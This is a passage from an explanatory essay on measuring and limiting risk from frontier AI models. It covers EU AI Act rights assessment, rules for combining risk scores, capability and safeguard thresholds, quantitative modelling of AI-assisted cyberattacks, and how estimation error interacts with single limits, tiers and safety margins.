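The legal scholar Karen Yeung asked in a 2025 paper whether companies can manage risks to rights alongside risks to health and safety, as Article 9 of the Act requires. Ziosi and colleagues cite the paper to support the view that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate clearly, even with verbal categories instead of numbers. Their probability is hard to estimate as well as their severity. A patient usually knows about an overdose, but a job applicant rejected by a program because of age may never learn the reason, so complaints are a poor guide to how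 often such discrimination happens.

The main reply is that companies implicitly rank harms whenever they choose which to reduce first. Suppose a company has one team of engineers, who can spend the next six months reducing either fraud or age discrimination. If they work on fraud, the company has put fraud first, even if nobody wrote down a reason. A written ranking would at least give applicants rejected because of their age something to challenge.

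*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act already weighs rights against other interests. The Act bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion may be just as great in both cases, so the different treatment must come from the purpose. The paper concludes that regulators can reconcile rights with measurement if they consider severity first and include this balancing.

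Lawyers also have ways to rank harms to the same right. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) sets out a method for assessing large online platforms under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The method grades interference with a right by its severity, duration and reversibility. For example, a platform that wrongly removes a post and restores it an hour later interferes with free expression far less than one that bans a candidate until after an election. The method leaves aside whether an interference is a violation, which is often a legal conclusion.

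This reply shows that people can rank interferences with the same right, and that they can't avoid setting priorities among different harms. But it doesn't show that a candidate's lost campaign has a correct dollar value. A company can rank discrimination above fraud this year without accepting that a large enough cut in fraud would justify more discrimination.

Putting a ranking into numbers also tends to draw the most attention to the harms that are easiest to measure. The AI risk modelling work that Jackson and colleagues review deals mainly with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and their review excludes algorithmic bias and job losses. Even with a good scale, assessors cannot rate harms they have not listed. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that AI providers generally knew about risks to privacy and non-discrimination but that many did not consider other rights.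 Providers of AI systems that assess children's reading, for instance, often failed to consider the right to education.

The EU has not specified how to calculate these risks. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if providers can decide how to measure and combine them, they can engage in "risk hacking" by picking a method that puts their own product in a lower category. For example, a provider with an unfavorable discrimination score could convert the harm to lost wages and report $2.5 million instead.

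### Can a low risk offset an intolerable one?

Even with a good scale for each harm, someone has to make one decision about the whole model. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks, and that it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Suppose an assessor scores two models from 1 (negligible) to 5 (intolerable) on three risks.

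| | Weapons | Fraud | Discrimination | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Under a worst-case rule, the assessor goes by the highest score, and so refuses model A and may allow model B. Under an average, model A looks safer because its low scores for fraud and discrimination bring the average down, despite an intolerable risk from weapons.

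Weights can correct this result. If weapons count three times as much as each of the other risks, model A scores 3.4 ((3 × 5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5) and model B still scores 3. Model A scores higher whenever weapons count more than twice as much as each other risk. But someone has to choose the weight, and a company that wants to release model A could argue for 1.9, which would keep its score below model B's. The scores are also only ranks, so averaging them has the same flaw as multiplying ranks in a risk matrix.

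The worst-case rule has its own faults. A model that scores 4 on all three risks gets the same result as one that scores 4 on weapons and 1 on the others, though the second is clearly safer. Reducing any risk except the highest also leaves the result unchanged. The rule handles trade-offs poorly too. Making a hiring program more accurate may cause it to reproduce past bias more closely, so the developer may be unable to bring both error and bias down to the same low level.

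Among published frameworks for assessing AI that include a formula, some take the highest score, some take an average, and some add certain scores and subtract others. They generally keep the same formula for every use, although a lack of transparency matters more in a program that diagnoses strokes than in one that estimates how long a car will take to charge.

Other industries sometimes allow offsetting. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a company accept a higher risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Offsetting makes sense when the risks are similar and fall on the same people. If a hospital replaces its warning system with an AI that misses slightly more cases of pneumonia but catches many more of sepsis, its patients are safer overall.

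The principle is much harder to defend for model A. The people who might die in an attack would gain nothing from less telephone fraud, and no saving for fraud victims could compensate them. Offsetting across different harms also requires an exchange rate between them, which the scales above do not provide.

A sensible compromise is to apply the limits first and the weights afterwards. Any single score of 5 would rule out release. For models that pass, a weighted sum could help a company decide which risks to reduce first, since a mistake in the weights would do less damage there than in a decision about release. The assessor would also need to judge the remaining risks together, as medical device makers must.

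A developer can sometimes release a model even if one of its capabilities poses an intolerable risk. If the danger comes from the model's knowledge of biology, the developer might block that knowledge in the public version and give full access only to vetted laboratories. The assessor would then score each version separately, and the public version might pass if the block is reliable. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have this option, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the block. In that case, the assessor has to judge the whole model by its score for weapons.

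## Does either design work when risk is hard to measure?

To score a model's weapons risk, an assessor has to estimate how likely an attack is. For the worst harms from AI, even a careful estimate could be ten times too high or too low. A single limit and a set of tiers both depend on this estimate, but the same error has different consequences under each.

### Why estimates of AI risk are weak

AI catastrophes lack the long records that help aviation regulators set numerical limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that a general-purpose model can malfunction or help attackers in more ways than anyone can list, and that a new model can suddenly change the odds of an attack. Attackers and defenders also react to each other, sometimes several times during one attack.

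Existing records are of limited help. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and companies sometimes hide break-ins to protect their reputations. The databases that track software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped anyone exploit those flaws.

Neither companies nor governments can estimate the risk well alone, because each has information the other lacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people want to carry out attacks and how skilled they are.

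### Setting capability thresholds from a risk limit

In that 2024 paper, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to use risk limits despite these problems. Analysts would start with an acceptable level of risk and work backwards to the capabilities that would push risk above it. The company would use those capabilities as its capability thresholds and rely mainly on them when deciding whether to release a model.

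This way, nobody has to estimate the risk again in the last weeks before a release, when the pressure to find a low number is greatest. Starting from one risk limit also makes thresholds for different dangers more consistent. Without it, a company could easily set a threshold for hacking that allows much more risk than its threshold for biology, and never notice.

But the proposal moves the uncertain estimate to an earlier stage without making it more accurate. If the analysts are wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, however precisely the company tests its model. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company could keep a threshold that seems too loose if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability had large benefits. This flexibility is sensible while estimates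 are poor, but it also makes it easy for a company to ignore an estimate it dislikes.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* developed the idea in 2025 by adding a threshold for safeguards. Once a developer has set the acceptable risk and knows how capable its model is, it can work out how effective the safeguards must be. If the limit is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and a model without safeguards would pose a 1-in-1,000 chance, the safeguards must stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. For a model that would pose a 1-in-100 chance, they must stop 99%. A developer that can't reach the required level has to pause. OpenAI had set no required level of this kind for Astra's 91.5% refusal rate.

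Companies have adopted the capability thresholds from the 2024 proposal but mostly skipped the rest. None of the five frameworks compared earlier sets a maximum probability of serious harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind.

### Modelling an attack step by step

Newer methods try to improve the estimates themselves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps. The voice assistant shows how they work, again with invented numbers:

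1. Choose a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the method. Here, small gangs use cloned voices to rob people by telephone.
2. Break the risk into four factors: the number of gangs, the calls each makes per year, the chance that a call succeeds, and the loss from each success.
3. Estimate the losses without AI. With 200 gangs, 10,000 calls each, a 1% success rate and $2,000 per success, they come to $40 million a year.
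4. Choose a measurable indicator of what the AI can do, such as its score on a test of holding a convincing conversation.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each score. If the assistant's score implies 10% more gangs, 10% more calls per gang and a 10% higher success rate, losses rise to about $53 million.
6. Combine the experts' ranges. A computer picks a value for each factor at random from within its range, calculates the losses, and repeats this thousands of times.

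If the added losses reach $100 million in 400 of 10,000 repetitions, the risk is 4%, the figure in the original fraud example. The central estimate of added losses is only about $13 million, so the 4% comes entirely from the less likely values in the experts' ranges, where the experts have the least evidence.

The first steps come from older industries. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts usually combine an event tree, which follows what might happen after a first event, with fault trees, which they use to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail. Murray and colleagues designed their version for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and don't claim that it works for slower, more diffuse harms such as job losses.

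### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from simple phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated that the best AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine.

The numbers took a lot of work to produce. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each had to give 50 estimates, discuss them with the others, and then revise them. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

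On the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

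The two scenarios in which risk fell are also doubtful. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, and cutting off the high values was enough on its own to lower the average.

The human experts were also less certain when they had to imagine a more capable AI. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than those of late 2025, so an estimate for a current model probably falls in the range where the experts were least sure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify which ones they disagree with. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is also much easier to disprove than a forecast that it will rise "significantly".

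### Starting from the threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Murray and colleagues use such networks mainly to combine the steps of a single attack, whereas Jackson and colleagues model the wider set of factors, including defences, that determine whether a threat crosses a threshold. Their case study is phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing, personal and numerous, but can also help to block them.

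A small network shows how new evidence changes the result. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a model gives phishing gangs substantial help. If it does, 10% of attacks succeed, and otherwise 4% do. The expected success rate is 5.8% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4%), below a threshold of 7%.

The analysts then run a test that gives a positive result for 80% of models that help substantially and 20% of those that don't. The result is positive, so the chance that this model helps substantially rises to:

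(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

The expected success rate rises to 7.8%, and the model crosses the threshold. An outsider can follow each step and dispute any of the numbers.

Larger networks are harder to fill in. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities (2¹⁰), and experts have little data for most of them. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

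### What the 22 experts left open

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts did not agree on which kind of model suits which risk. If two groups use different kinds of model for the same scenario, even comparing their results is difficult.

Most current risk models treat the factors they multiply as independent, but an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an analyst multiplies four factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result could be off by a factor of about nine. If all four errors go in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81 (3⁴). Modelling the connections between factors would help, but ten factors have 45 pairs, and each pair needs another uncertain estimate.

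Another problem is that analysts can model only a few scenarios. Any they leave out add nothing to the total, so many estimates may be lower bounds. A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one when compared with a limit. If the modelled scenarios alone exceed the limit, the developer has good reason to stop, but if they don't, the scenarios left out could still take the total over it.

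The hardest problem may be checking the risk models. Analysts can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes they want to predict have not happened. Controlled trials can test parts of a model, such as its estimate of how much an AI helps novice hackers. Analysts can also check whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the result, but neither method shows that the final number is right.

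The experts generally thought analysts should update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates. They did not settle how often that would be or who should build the models. Some wanted AI companies to produce the first version and outsiders to challenge it. The workshop report warns against letting one organisation both advise a company and audit it.

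There was more agreement that the field needs several models of each risk. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but both predict that identity checks would reduce it more than better refusals would. That is enough to decide which safeguard to adopt first, but not whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Weak estimates are therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for enforcing any limit.

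### A tenfold error under each design

Suppose analysts estimate that a model has a 3-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster. This is their median estimate, so they think the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it. They are 90% confident that the true risk is within a factor of ten of the estimate, between 3 in a million and 3 in 10,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, the chance that the true risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 is:

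1 − Φ(1.645 × log₁₀(10 ÷ 3)) = 1 − Φ(0.86) ≈ 20%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 90% of the curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle.

The table compares a single line at 1 in 10,000 with tiers that are each one power of ten wide.

| True yearly risk | Chance | Release under the single line | Assigned tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | 0.8% | Correct | At least two tiers too high |
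| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 21% | Correct | One tier too high |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 59% | Correct | Correct |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 19% | Wrong | One tier too low |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | Wrong | At least two tiers too low |

The single limit gives the wrong answer about 20% of the time and the tiers about 41% of the time. The 41% is close to the best case for the tiers, because the estimate is near the middle of a tier. If it were at the edge, the chance of an error would be about 55%.

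However, the tiers are not twice as dangerous as the single line. About half of their errors are ones the single line also makes, where the true risk is above 1 in 10,000. In the rest, the model gets more protection than it needs. Almost all the errors are also off by only one tier.

Which error is worse depends on the harm. When the true risk is over the limit in this example, it averages about 29 in 100,000. If the disaster would kill a million people, that is 290 expected deaths a year, worth about $4 billion at the US Transportation Department's value of $13.7 million per life. If the true risk is a tier lower than the estimate, the company might waste $20 million a year on safeguards. For a disaster of this size, rating the risk too low is clearly worse. For telephone fraud, the two errors could be much closer in severity, since unnecessary identity checks also shut out honest customers.

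A single limit can also block a model whose true risk is under the limit. If the estimate were 3 in 10,000, the company would have to withhold the model and users would lose all its benefits, although there would be a 22% chance that the true risk was under the limit. Under a tiered scheme, an equally large error lower down the scale changes only which safeguards the company must add. Uncertainty therefore does less harm under a tiered scheme at most boundaries, but not at the one above which the company must withhold the model.

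Whoever sets a limit must also specify which estimate has to meet it. In this example the median is 3 in 100,000, but the mean is about 8 in 100,000 because the high values pull it up. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. If the analysts were less certain and thought they might be off by a factor of 13, the mean would exceed 1 in 10,000 even with the same median.

### How large should a safety margin be?

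If a regulator wants at most a 5% chance of releasing a model whose risk is over the limit, and estimates may be off by a factor of ten, the working limit has to be a tenth of the real one, or 1 in 100,000. The model in the example would then fail, although there is an 80% chance that its true risk is acceptable.

Better measurement allows a smaller margin. If the estimate could be off by at most a factor of three, a threefold margin would be enough. The working limit would then be about 3.3 in 100,000, and the model would pass. Tying the margin to the error therefore gives companies a reason to pay for better studies, but also to overstate their confidence.

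Caputo and colleagues want margins of this kind, with smaller ones where analysts can measure the risk more accurately. They also want larger margins at higher tiers, and stronger evidence before the margin for a dangerous system is reduced. This fits the example, where an error lower on the scale means a few missing safeguards, but an error at the top could mean releasing a model that nobody should release.

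Koessler and colleagues also favour larger margins for more severe and irreversible harms. They describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. The rule limits the yearly probability to 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and to 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

Margins also limit how narrow tiers can usefully be. If each tier is one power of ten wide and the margin is also tenfold, every system moves up one tier, which has the same effect as lowering every boundary tenfold. Tiers two powers of ten wide would suit this level of uncertainty better, because an estimate in the middle of a tier would have a 10% chance of being in the wrong one instead of 41%.

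Companies often include no margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues, although the EU's code of practice requires one. Choosing the size of a margin is difficult, which led Anthropic to drop its fixed one, but having no margin amounts to assuming that the estimate is exactly right.

### When the numbers run out

For some harms, a numerical estimate isn't useful, however wide the margin. Caputo and colleagues suggest that assessors use numbers where they can, otherwise define tiers by scenarios, and if they can't do that either, define them by what the model can do.

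*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also suggests an option between numbers and scenarios, which is to describe the harm in words but limit its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This avoids having to quantify the severity of the damage, but it still requires a probability, and "damage" could mean anything from a broken pump to a national blackout.

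Caputo and colleagues chose cybersecurity as a good place to start using numbers because the field has long experience of managing risk. Yet human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten in that field. If assessors can't yet settle decisions with numbers in cybersecurity, they will have to use scenarios or capabilities for most other catastrophic risks too.

The fallback order is still useful because it shows what an assessor gives up at each stage. Capability tests are the easiest to repeat but reveal the least about how likely the harm is. A company that relies on them should explain why it could not use a scenario or a number, and try those again when better evidence arrives.

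### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many of these estimates concern marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for harms that existed before AI, such as fraud and hacking, as long as analysts state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

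Developers measure added risk against different baselines, and the choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the limit on added risk is 5 in 100,000 per year, and each of ten successive models raises the risk by 2 in 100,000 over the previous one. If the baseline is always the previous model, all ten pass, and the total added risk reaches 20 in 100,000, four times the limit. If the baseline is a world without AI, the third model fails, because it brings the total to 6 in 100,000.

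Companies have a reasonable argument for the moving baseline. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one may prevent very little harm. But every company can make this argument about every other, and none of their estimates include the total risk. A company could reasonably report both the marginal risk, to show what its own release would change, and the total risk, to compare with a limit.

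However, the total is becoming harder to measure. As criminals use AI for more of their work, analysts see fewer attacks without it, and Jackson and colleagues expect that they may eventually have to recruit volunteers for experiments to find out how much AI adds. Old records are an imperfect baseline because defences have also changed. A regulator that wants a fixed baseline should therefore measure it soon, while there are still enough attacks without AI to study.
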